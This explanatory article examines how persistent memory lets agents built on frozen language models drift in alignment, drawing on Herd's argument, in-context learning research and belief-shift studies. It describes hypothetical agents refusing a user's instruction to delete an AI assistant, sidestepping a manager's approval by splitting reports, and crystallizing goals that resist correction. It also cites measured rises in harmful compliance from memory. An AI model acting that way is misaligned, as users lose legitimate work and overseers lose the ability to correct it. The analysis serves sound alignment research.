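# How agents built from stateless language models learn through prompts, notes and tools, and what this does to their alignment

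## Frozen models and the agents built around them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train a model over months and then release it with its internal numbers frozen. An AI agent is a larger system built around such a model. Ordinary software gives the model a task, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching the web or editing a file, feeds back the results, and often saves notes for later. Between the agent's first day of work and its hundredth, the model stays the same, but the notes change, and often so does the agent's behavior.

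Developers test a model before they release it, but users work with an agent that has since accumulated notes of its own. Seth Herd (2025) argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that this kind of memory may let an agent's alignment (how closely it acts as people intend) change after release.

### What a model computes in one call

The model takes as input a sequence of tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It applies a fixed series of calculations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The same process produces long chains of reasoning and requests to use a tool, which are text in a format that the software recognises.

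A model's weights are the numbers it uses in its calculations. Training sets them in two phases, as Simon Willison explained in *Training is not the same as chatting* (2024). The model first learns to continue terabytes of text, and is then trained to favor continuations that people find useful. The result is a file of many gigabytes. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who described tens of thousands of identical servers loading the same file. Nothing a user types into a chat changes that file. A company may later use chats as training data, but that produces a new model.

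Programmers call a function like this stateless because it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Its output depends on the weights, the current input and random sampling. Someone who gives a name in the first message of a chat can still ask for it back in the tenth, because the chat software sends the conversation again with every new message. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and gives the example of a knock-knock joke, which makes sense only if each request repeats the lines so far. A developer who follows Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also resends the conversation by default. Both companies will also store the transcript on their own servers, which is convenient but gives the model no memory. OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input on each turn.

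Anthropic also lets developers write the model's earlier replies. The model then receives a transcript with replies attributed to it that it never produced, and it has no separate record to check them against. So the model receives an agent's past only as text, which someone else may have written.

### Where an agent keeps its state

The software around the model is called its scaffold, or harness. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes scaffolding as code that augments a model, usually without altering its internals, and also as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. A session is one run of an agent on a task. For each model call in a session, the scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, the task, notes from earlier sessions, the conversation so far and any tool results.

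Within a session, most of the agent's state sits in the context, which grows with every step. Each model has a context window, a cap on the tokens in one request, which was 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and is a million for some current Anthropic models. When the context nears the cap, many scaffolds use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* adds that responses get worse as a conversation grows, which is another reason to compact. Whatever the summary leaves out is gone from the context. Anthropic lets developers supply their own summary prompt for cases where the default one drops something that a later turn needs.

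Persistent memory is text or data that remains after a session ends. It may be a short file of notes that the scaffold can load whole, or a database of thousands of entries. For a database that large, the scaffold needs retrieval, a rule for picking which entries to load. Under a common rule, described in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and loads the few entries closest to the current task.

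State also persists in places not usually called memory. When a coding agent edits a project, the edited files are still there in the next session. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) counts the agent's own code as memory for procedures, alongside the weights. That seems fair, since an agent that rewrites one of its scripts will work differently afterwards. When several agents work together, each agent's messages enter the others' contexts. In Hu, Liu and colleagues' formal model in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the history an agent sees can include other agents' contributions as well as tool outputs and shared workspaces.

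### Memory features in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context, then loads instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself from users' corrections and preferences. The agent's own notes are on by default in local sessions. They are plain text files with an index. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index load at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens the rest of the notes when it needs them. Anthropic says that both the instructions and the notes are context and that the software doesn't enforce them. A developer who wants to be certain that an action is blocked has to block it in code.

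OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature that is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, once a user turns it on, Codex converts earlier threads into local files in the background and inserts them into later sessions. An optional setting excludes threads that used web search or certain outside tools from memory.

Developers who build their own agents get the parts separately. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests an operation such as viewing a directory or creating a file, and the developer's application carries it out. Anthropic automatically instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context could vanish at any moment. Anthropic's hosted agents can share a memory store across many sessions, and *Using agent memory* explains how to correct bad entries and trace changes through saved versions.

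Both companies also reorganise memory between sessions, a process they call dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a research preview, reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model saved mostly on request. In 2026, OpenAI announced a version in *Dreaming* that builds memory from past chats in the background.

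### The loop in symbols

Let x be the task, M the memory, M(x) the part of it that the scaffold retrieves for x, and π_θ the model with weights θ. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's output y as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where the square brackets join the task and the retrieved text into one input. Afterwards the scaffold updates the memory:

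M_next = U(M, x, y, r)

Here r is feedback, such as a test result, a user's correction or the absence of an error message, and U is the update rule. In practice, U often includes another call to the same model, asking it to write down whatever may help later. Hu and colleagues split the update into formation, which extracts candidate notes, and evolution, which merges them into the store, settles conflicts and discards notes that seem useless. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) adds a term for internal operations, which covers dreaming, where the memory can change while the agent has no task.

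The agent's behaviour is the map from x to y, which depends on M as well as θ. Even with θ fixed, changing M can change the agent's behaviour, provided that the scaffold retrieves the new text and the model responds to it. Researchers call this effect in-context learning. *Position* (2025) contrasts language models with traditional agents on the ground that a model carries no state from one step to the next. That is true of the model, but the scaffold carries state between steps.

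An outside memory can, in principle, greatly extend what a frozen model can compute. Schuurmans noted in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that a deterministic model that reads inputs of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans connected one such model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a simple dictionary of names and values that served as its memory. In each cycle, a short program fetched the next prompt from the dictionary, sent it to the model, picked out any assignments in the reply and stored them. With fifteen instruction prompts, the combination simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm given enough time and memory. Schuurmans changed no weights and deliberately kept the connecting code too weak to be the source of the extra power. The result concerns what such a system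 can compute and leaves open whether an agent can learn anything useful from ordinary notes.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested something closer to everyday use. One of their agents writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. They gave it 2,392 tasks, always with the same model and the same 100 starting records in memory, and varied only the rule for storing new ones (U). The agent got 16.89% of the tasks right when it stored nothing new, 13.04% when it stored every attempt, and 38.86% when it stored only the attempts that matched the known answers. The storage rule alone therefore made nearly a threefold difference. A working agent seldom has an answer key, but using a language model to judge the attempts instead gave 31.35%. On a network-security task, the storage rule barely mattered, with every result between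 60% and 64%.

### Three sessions and a false note

Herd's example of a useful memory is that TPS reports belong in the folder ./Reports/TPS. Suppose an office agent starts with an empty memory, and in its first session a user asks it to file the March TPS report. Its context holds the task but no notes, so it lists the folders and opens a few until it finds the February report in ./Reports/TPS, then saves the March one there. The update rule then adds one line to memory, "TPS reports go in ./Reports/TPS."

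The second session comes a month later. The scaffold loads that one-line note, which is the only record of the search in the new context. The April report is ready, and the agent saves it straight to the right folder. The weights and the kind of task are the same as before, but the agent no longer has to search because it has the note. In the third session, the user asks for a summary of the year's reports so far. Nobody anticipated this request when the agent wrote the note, but the note still gives the folder's location, so the agent opens the folder and starts reading.

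The agent could instead have ended the first session by saving a false note that TPS reports go in ./Reports/Shared, a folder the company's clients can open. It may have misread a listing. In the second session, it saves the April report there and gets no error. This is the same feedback it got when the note was true, so the update rule may well add that the April report went to the shared folder without problems. In the third session, the agent opens ./Reports/Shared and finds one report instead of four. If it searches for the others, it may discover the mistake and correct the note. If it doesn't, the user gets a summary of one month, and the memory holds two lines that support each other, and a real file in the folder seems to confirm both.

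This can happen without a faulty model, because saving to the shared folder was reasonable given the note. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern in their agents, which closely followed a retrieved record, including its mistakes, when its task resembled the current one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, where a stored error affects behaviour, from reproduction, where the error's influence ends up in a new note. Saving the April report in the wrong folder is propagation, and the extra line about it is reproduction.

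### The model's alignment and the agent's

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations their instructions don't cover. The more it pursues other goals or ignores limits they would want it to respect, the more misaligned it is.

The alignment of a model alone depends on how π_θ responds across the contexts it may be given. The alignment of an agent also depends on its memory, tools and update rule. Herd uses the term "effective alignment" for how far the whole agent, with its present memory and tools, acts as intended. Effective alignment can differ between two agents that share a model, and it can change in a single agent over a month.

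The misfiled report is a borderline case. Nobody intended clients to see it, so the agent's effective alignment fell, but most people would say the agent was mistaken about a fact, not that it had acquired bad aims. The word "misaligned" would fit much better if the note had been an instruction to skip the approval step because it only slows things down. The mechanism would be the same, because the scaffold loads either note as text.

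Zhao and colleagues measured such a gap between a model and the agent around it. They filled an agent's memory with notes from harmless web tasks and then gave it harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the model, the share of those requests the agent carried out rose from 37% to 50%, although the model's weights had not changed.

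## The argument that memory changes alignment

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in the neuroscience of decision-making, had already argued in April 2025 that people should expect this kind of change from agents that learn on the job. He made the case in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work a person can. The post is informal, but its argument breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

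1. An agent that learns on the job is worth much more than one that can't, so companies will build agents that learn.
2. Useful learning means storing new beliefs, and the beliefs worth storing are those that change what the agent does.
3. Most new beliefs just help an agent pursue its goals, but some change how it interprets them.
4. Developers can't easily block those beliefs without also blocking useful ones.
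5. So an agent's effective alignment can change after release.

A "belief" here is any stored or inferred claim that shapes what the agent says and does, whatever goes on inside it. Herd concluded only that alignment can change, and didn't claim to know how often it will or in which direction. He also counted retraining a model on its own experiences as a kind of memory. The argument applies to plain notes too, if a model can learn enough to matter from text in its context. One commenter on the post denied that it can.

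### Where the argument came from

Herd had been writing about this since at least 2018, when he published a book chapter on goal changes in intelligent systems. In *The alignment stability problem*, published in early 2023, he complained that researchers thought a lot about how to align an AI and much less about how to keep it aligned. Some of the optimism at the time rested on neural networks not learning after release and doing little on their own initiative. Herd expected people to build systems that kept learning and acted more on their own initiative, and he wrote that continued learning would probably change a system's understanding of what its goals mean.

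Alignment researchers often illustrate this with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Each time the machine learns better physics, it has to work out again which things in the world count as diamond. An assistant that balances many vaguer goals, such as being helpful and doing no harm, has the same difficulty with each one.

Herd turned to language models in April 2023 with *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, just after the appearance of AutoGPT, an early agent program that could retrieve text from its own earlier steps. He was fairly hopeful about such agents because people can give them goals in plain English and read much of their reasoning. But he conceded that none of this dealt with drift in how an agent interprets its goals "as experience and learning accrue". He tentatively suggested adding a goal of staying stable to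 the agent's instructions, but noted in a footnote that an agent with that goal might resist people who want to correct it.

Herd's 2025 post addresses the gap he had left open. By then he thought that ordinary commercial pressure would produce the kind of learning that causes the trouble.

### Why companies would build agents that learn

Herd compares agents without memory to people with dense anterograde amnesia, a rare condition in which someone keeps their old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories. Such a person could do data entry from written instructions, but they would never learn to recognise recurring errors, and a supervisor couldn't help by mentioning once that two of the fields often get swapped. The supervisor could only write longer instructions, and Herd reports that developers find it just as maddening to manage agents this way. Forgetting also wastes computing.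 If an agent has reasoned its way to a solution at some expense, its owner doesn't want to pay for the same reasoning next week, or risk that it fails the second time.

When Herd wrote this, he knew of no agent with the kind of memory he had in mind. Developers were choosing what their agents learned, and he thought the agents were too incompetent to direct their own memory. That is now out of date, since Claude Code and Codex can both write notes for themselves. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats memory outside the weights as one of the main components of an agent, along with reusable skills and standard ways of communicating.

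Companies evidently expect to benefit from memory, which is all the argument requires. The fact that they built these features doesn't show that the benefits are large. Among the commenters on Herd's post, Raphael Roche thought ChatGPT seemed more intelligent as its memory file filled up, while the writer gwern saw no clear big benefit from the version of memory OpenAI released in 2025. Storing every attempt even made Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent worse.

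### How a new belief can change what a goal requires

Herd observed that nobody bothers to remember a conclusion that wouldn't change how they act. The change in behavior is usually harmless, as when an office agent learns which folder the reports go in. Herd also gives more worrying cases, beginning with children.

Suppose a child who likes sausages and has never wanted to hurt an animal learns that meat comes from killing animals, and becomes a vegetarian. The child already cared about animals, and now believes that eating meat harms them. Someone who saw only what the child ate would conclude that the child had acquired a new value. Herd also describes a child who discovers that lying can get them what they want. This child still wants rewards and wants to avoid punishment, but now pursues these goals differently.

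Herd imagines an agent that developers have trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people. While working on something else, the agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and it stores that conclusion in memory. It then applies the same commitments to a different set of beings.

A small calculation shows how much can follow from this. Let B be the set of beings that the agent counts as people, and h_i(a) the harm that an action a does to being i. An agent whose one rule is to do the least harm to people picks the action with the smallest total

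H(a) = Σ h_i(a), summed over every i in B

Say a user asks the agent to delete an old AI assistant along with all its notes. Refusing would take up an afternoon of the user's time, which counts as 2 units of harm. Deleting would do no harm to the user and 10 units to the assistant, if harm to an assistant counts at all. If B contains only humans, deleting scores 0 and refusing scores 2, so the agent deletes. If B also includes the assistant, deleting scores 10 and refusing still scores 2, so the agent refuses. The rule and the harm figures are the same in both cases. Adding one member to B reverses the decision, and a single line in a memory file could add that member.

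Language models don't follow a formula like this, and Herd noted in 2023 that agents built on them are not strict maximizers. The calculation shows only that what an agent does depends on its beliefs about the world as well as its goal, even when the goal is fixed. Experiments are needed to measure how much a given note changes a given model's behavior, since training may have left the model inclined to ignore it.

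In Herd's examples, the child could check where meat comes from, but no observation settles whether an AI counts as a person. An agent that concluded it does would therefore be less likely to run into evidence against that belief. Many children also learn where meat comes from and keep eating it. A belief changes conduct only in combination with existing values, so it is hard to tell from reading a note what an agent will do with it.

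### Telling harmful beliefs from useful ones

That difficulty bears on Herd's claim that developers can't simply filter out the bad beliefs. He gave little argument for it. He wrote that preventing such learning "seems desirable but difficult", because it is hard to separate from the learning that makes an agent capable.

A reviewer, human or AI, could probably spot a note declaring that AIs are people, but a true and useful note can be harder to judge. Suppose the office agent writes down that reports under ten pages go out without a manager's approval. The note saves everyone time, but an agent could also use it to avoid the manager by cutting a long report in two. Deleting the note would take away a useful fact about the office. If the reviewer keeps it, whether the agent exploits the rule depends on how it weighs finishing quickly against the purpose of having a manager check the report.

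Zhao and colleagues' result makes Herd's claim more plausible, because a reviewer looking for dangerous beliefs would probably have found little to remove from the study's notes on harmless web tasks. The result also suggests that an agent can start to behave worse without drawing any conclusion about what its goals mean, so the problem may be broader than Herd described.

### The objection that only beliefs changed

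One might answer that the agent's values haven't changed in any of these stories. The agent that refuses to delete the assistant still wants to avoid harming people. It has made a mistake, or perhaps a discovery, about who counts as a person. This answer rests on the respectable philosophical point that no fact by itself implies that anyone ought to want anything.

Herd grants much of this. In *The alignment stability problem*, he noted that people who lose their religion mostly still want to help others and only revise their beliefs about how. When a commenter objected that clever people do change their goals, he replied that in many cases they are changing subgoals that serve an unchanged central goal. He told another commenter that his concern was whether an AI's interpretation of its central goal might change.

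Safety depends on how the agent behaves. When an agent refuses a user's instruction, it doesn't help the user that the agent's deepest values are intact. Developers tested the model's behavior before release, and if a stored belief changes that behavior, the test results no longer describe the agent. Its effective alignment has changed, whether or not its deepest values have.

The distinction still matters for repairs. Someone can delete a false note or show the agent evidence against it, and an agent that misfiled a report by mistake will presumably cooperate. Both remedies are less likely to work if the agent's aims have changed, because it may then have a reason to keep the note or write it again.

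### Whether a note can be a belief

A different objection is that a line in a file isn't a belief. Philosophers have argued over a very similar case. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because information counts as a belief if it plays the right role in guiding action.

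Clark and Chalmers also imagined a Twin Otto, whose body is physically identical to Otto's. He once wrote the wrong address, 51st Street, in his notebook, so he walks there. Two office agents that run on the same weights differ in the same way if one has the right folder in its notes and the other has the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also draws on Clark and Chalmers, and describes the storage that scaffolds add to a model as "much like a notebook".

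Otto's case has four features that led Clark and Chalmers to count his notes as beliefs. He rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting the notebook, he can get at the information easily, he accepts what he reads automatically, and he consciously endorsed it when he wrote it down. Agents' notes fit these to varying degrees:

- **Consulting the notes:** Claude Code loads the start of its index in every conversation, which makes those notes about as constant as Otto's notebook. In a large database, a relevant entry that the retrieval rule misses can't guide anything.
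- **Easy access:** *Memory in the Loop* (2026) turns this into an engineering test. A store is eligible to be part of an agent's own working memory if reading it is cheap compared with a step of reasoning. A store inside the agent's own process takes about 100 microseconds to read, and one across a network about 110 milliseconds.
- **Automatic acceptance:** Xiong and colleagues' agents came close to this, since they followed retrieved records closely, mistakes included. A model can also respond to a note with doubt.
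- **Past endorsement:** An agent's own notes arguably meet this condition, and text that an outsider has planted doesn't. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that the condition is necessary, and left open whether Otto believes something that another person has slipped into his notebook.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reject the whole approach. They argue that one thing can be closely connected to another without being part of it, as the nerve cells that drive a muscle are not part of the muscle. They also hold that thinking requires states whose meaning doesn't come from social convention, whereas the words in a notebook get their meaning from convention. By that standard an agent's notes aren't beliefs, and a skeptic could make the same objection to the model itself.

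Clark has also been cautious about language models. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected GPT-3.5 to a database of 58 of Clark's publications to answer questions about his philosophy. They concluded that the combination was not an extended AI system. But the researchers filled the database themselves and a separate app searched it, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to an agent that writes and consults its own notes.

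Herd's argument doesn't depend on settling these questions. It depends only on stored text reliably affecting what the agent does, and a close connection between the two is enough for that. Adams and Aizawa would agree that Otto ends up on 53rd Street and Twin Otto on 51st because their notebooks differ. The functional sense of "belief" is therefore enough here. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* similarly attributes beliefs and desires to such agents because they help to predict what the agents do.

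### Value crystallization

Herd also considered what might happen if the agent reflected on the beliefs it had picked up one at a time, compared them with its goals and tried to make everything consistent. He called this value crystallization. At the extreme, the agent would reach reflective stability, a state in which it endorses its own goals and acts to keep them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes the challenge for alignment as designing alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it had the option.

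Herd explained why reflection might lead there in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, a post from September 2025. An agent might want to make a billion paperclips and collect a million stamps. It can't pursue both with full effort, so it has to decide which comes first. It may then notice that its goals could change later, and that it might then achieve neither. An agent that cares about either goal therefore has a reason to rank them and to make sure that its later self sticks to the ranking. If it has persistent memory, an obvious way to try is to write the ranking down.

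Herd compares this to a liquid turning solid. A current assistant is liquid because it takes on whatever goal the user supplies. After crystallizing, an agent would have explicit beliefs about its priorities and be harder to redirect. That would be excellent if the agent had settled on following instructions or treating people well, and very bad if it had settled on something else. Herd thinks the outcome might depend heavily on the order in which the agent happens to think of things, or might be quite predictable to someone who understood the model's starting point well enough.

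An agent might also keep drifting. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025) describes a scenario in which an agent's growing memories push it into situations unlike those it was trained on. Developers retrain it whenever their lie detectors go off, but it drifts again, and each correction works a little less well. Misalignment that the detectors miss goes uncorrected, so over time it is the kind that remains. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, has argued that some goals may also spread by leading agents to write them into memory.

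### When a model reasons about its goals

Herd once hoped that crystallization would help almost by default. A system not yet as smart as a person would adopt the goal its developers gave it, see the value of keeping that goal, and protect it as it grew more capable. By September 2025 he thought this unlikely without deliberate work. An agent has reason to check which goals are most important before it fixes its priorities, and that check could lead it to reinterpret its goals.

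He illustrates this with an imaginary future agent called SuperClaude, which is kind, ethical and thorough, and has a little long-term memory. A user asks it to evaluate a product. SuperClaude sorts the reviews into real and fake, then asks itself why it was doing that. It was trying to judge how good the product is, because the user had asked it to. Nearly always, it stops there and hands over its results. But the habit of asking what a task is for, which makes it good at long projects, could also lead it to ask why it does what users ask.

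A model that tries to work out its top-level goals won't find a full written answer, because those goals are implicit in its weights. It might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful in the way its creators intended. It might also decide that "helpfulness" just means going along with whatever text came earlier in its context, or that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe.

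Training discourages such conclusions, since a model that abandons its task halfway through fails and gets no reward. Herd worries that this pressure fades once the model stops abandoning tasks during training. The model would then have just enough resistance for the situations it met in training, and a stronger push after release could overcome it. Memory makes this problem considerably worse, because an agent that saves a strange conclusion may need to reach it only once, while a stateless model would lose it after the session.

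One objection is that a nice model will choose nice goals. Herd acknowledges that nice people mostly do, and that few kind ten-year-olds grow up to be sadists. But he attributes this partly to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which keep working while a person's opinions change, and which language models lack. He compares relying on a model's niceness to hoping that a brilliant and very unusual child raised in a cult will have the same values at twenty as at four. He lists many goals that would fit the behavior of today's models, and doubts that the intended one is more likely than all the others together. He calls this estimate "incredibly inexact". A long list of possible goals doesn't show how probable any of them is, and training may favor the intended goal much more strongly than the list suggests.

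Herd has since suggested that a reasonably well-aligned model could make itself better aligned by thinking over its conduct and learning from its conclusions, as a person does after doing something they regret. He had retraining in mind more than notes, called the idea a vague hope, and thought developers would need to watch closely where the process was going. He told a commenter on the April post that aligning the language model remains important because it is still the core of a learning agent, but that existing alignment work probably leaves a gap.

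There was very little direct evidence when Herd wrote. The closest experiment he could find was by Lucassen and colleagues. By his account, it tested whether models of the GPT-4 era would sensibly step back from a subgoal to the larger goal behind it, but not what they would conclude about their top-level goals. Herd also ran one long session with Claude Opus 4.1 and steered it into reasoning about its own goals. It produced many of his arguments with substantial prodding, and more or less unprompted it raised the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals. But this was a single conversation, Herd led it with a theory already in mind, and the model had no lasting memory in which to store its conclusions.

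## How text in the context changes what a model believes and does

Herd's argument depends on stored text changing what a model does while its weights stay the same. This plainly happens to some degree, since a chatbot will answer in French if the user asks it to. It is less obvious how far the effect spreads, and whether text about one subject can change how an agent behaves on another. Researchers explain in-context learning in two main ways. One treats the context as evidence about what sort of text the model is continuing, and the other shows that a context has the same effect as a temporary change to the weights.

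### Context as evidence

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could pick up a pattern from a short list. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word after "Marie Curie was". Nobody had trained it specifically to learn from such lists. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) attributed this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts its next words better once it has inferred that the document is a biography. In the same way, a model can infer the pattern that the examples in a prompt share and use it to predict what comes next.

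Let c be the context, x a new question, y a possible answer and h a hypothesis about what kind of text or character produced the context. Then

p(y|x,c) = Σ_h p(y|x,h) p(h|c)

The model averages the hypotheses' predictions, giving more weight to the hypotheses that the context makes more probable. Xie and colleagues proved that, for artificial training data, the right hypothesis comes to dominate this average as the number of examples grows, if it differs enough from the others. This holds even though a prompt made of unrelated examples looks unlike any training document.

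Suppose a model has only two hypotheses about the assistant in a transcript, that it is careful or that it is careless. Careless assistants are rare, so the odds that this one is careless start at 1 to 999. A careless assistant is three times as likely as a careful one to give each piece of reckless advice in the context. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it once per example. After six examples the odds are 729 to 999, a probability of about 0.42. A seventh example raises the probability to about 0.69.

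| Reckless examples in the context | Probability that the assistant is careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

Suppose a user now asks how to treat a child's fever, and that a careless assistant would give a dangerous answer 80% of the time, while a careful assistant would do so 0.1% of the time. The chance of a dangerous answer is then about 0.2% with no examples and 55% after seven. The examples raise this chance even if they are all about money, because they are evidence of whether the assistant is careless, and the same assistant gives the medical advice.

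Safety training could make the careless character rarer. If the starting odds were 1 to 999,999, it would take thirteen examples instead of seven to pass even odds, so making the character a thousand times rarer doesn't quite double the number of examples needed. Training the model to bring the likelihood ratio close to 1 would work better, because the model would then treat bad examples in its context as weak evidence of how it should answer.

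Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted this kind of model to real ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a personality such as psychopathy or narcissism, and measured how probable it then made another answer of the same type. The probability followed the S-shape of the table, flat at first and then steep. Their formula is

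log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b the log of the starting odds, and γ and α constants fitted to the data. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with results that they had held back from the fitting. The exponent means that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, so the constant ratio of 3 in the toy case is too generous. With α at 0.5, for illustration, the toy model would need 40 examples to pass even odds. Bigelow and colleagues tested only small models, and their formula describes average behavior better than single answers. But the steep part of the curve is worrying for anyone who tests an agent, because the agent might look stable through dozens of examples and then change within a few more.

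The Bayesian account also assumes that the model learned the right hypothesis in training, so it better explains how a context selects a character than how a model could learn a new concept.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Another line of work examines the arithmetic inside the model. In late 2022, groups led by Akyürek, von Oswald and Dai argued that a model reading examples does something like gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step during training. Most of their mathematics covered simplified models, often on tasks such as fitting a line to points. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues derived an equivalence that holds for any context.

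A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from the rest of the context into the current token and passes on a list of numbers. A second network then begins by multiplying that list by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the list that attention produces without some piece of context, and a_c the list with it. With the context present, the second network computes W·a_c. It would get the same result from a alone if its weights were W + ΔW, where

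ΔW = W(a_c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, with single numbers in place of lists, if W is 5, a is 2 and a_c is 3, the network computes 5 × 3 = 15. The formula gives ΔW = 5 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 2.5, so the altered weight is 7.5, and multiplying it by the old input of 2 also gives 15. Of all the weight changes that reproduce this result, ΔW is the smallest. Standard models also need a small correction to a second set of parameters in each block. When Dherin and colleagues checked the full version in a ten-layer model, the two calculations agreed to about six decimal places.

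However, this equivalence holds only for one token at a time. The weight change depends on a, which depends on the token that the model is processing, so every token needs its own ΔW, and no single edited model exactly equals the original model plus a note. Dherin and colleagues could approximate one by averaging over as many as 100 sample queries, but they did this in a one-layer model trained to fit straight lines. The model's actual weights never change, and the effect ends when the text leaves the context. Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that the link to gradient descent comes partly from algebra, since any series of additions to the weights can be rewritten as gradient descent on a suitably chosen measure of error.

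The formula's main drawback for alignment is that it can't be used to predict which notes will affect which decisions, because it applies equally to a phone number and a manifesto. The Bayesian account, by contrast, predicts that text will matter most when it is strong evidence about the kind of character that is answering.

### Changed answers after debates and books

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's views change as it works. They asked the model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, then asked the same question again with all of that text still in the context.

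In some tasks, another model tried to change the model's mind. The two debated a moral dilemma or a risky request for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. In other tasks, which involved no deliberate persuasion, the model read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, or researched political topics on the web, and then answered survey questions on topics like gun control.

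Geng and colleagues recorded the model's stated belief and its behavior each time. To measure stated belief, they had the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. To measure behavior, they had it choose an action or a software tool to complete a task. Each option implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant implies some sympathy for veganism. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

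| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

A shift here means that the model switched sides, so GPT-5 ended up choosing the opposite statement on 54.7% of the debate questions. When it rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its rating moved by 29.2 points on average. The debates also covered questions on which models tend to disagree. For the risky requests, the researchers picked cases that one model accepted and the other refused, so a shift could mean that a model became more cautious. They report that Claude often refused and tended to convince its partner that the request was harmful.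 The percentages also include any flips that happened by chance, since a nearly undecided model will sometimes give different answers.

Models' stated beliefs and actions often diverged. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs but 40.0% of its actions, while DeepSeek changed more of its stated beliefs than its actions. Geng and colleagues suggest that a model's actions depend on the task's demands and safety constraints as well as on its position. They point out that people's words and actions also diverge, for instance when someone gives the socially acceptable answer to a survey. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

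The research task is the closest to what a working agent does, and it changed stated beliefs least. The researchers attribute this to the research software, which collected short excerpts and summaries, whereas the reading task supplied whole books. But actions changed about as often after research as after reading. A page of notes may influence an agent's choices as much as a book does, or much of the measured change in actions may be chance variation in which tool the model picks. Either way, asking an agent for its opinions is a poor way to check whether its behavior has changed.

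To test why the answers changed, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in a text that were most relevant to the survey question. On ten selected topics, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time after reading conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. So the model can't have been responding mainly to arguments about the topic. The general slant of the text seems to have been enough, which fits the idea that a context works as evidence about who is speaking.

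### Misaligned answers from a few bad examples

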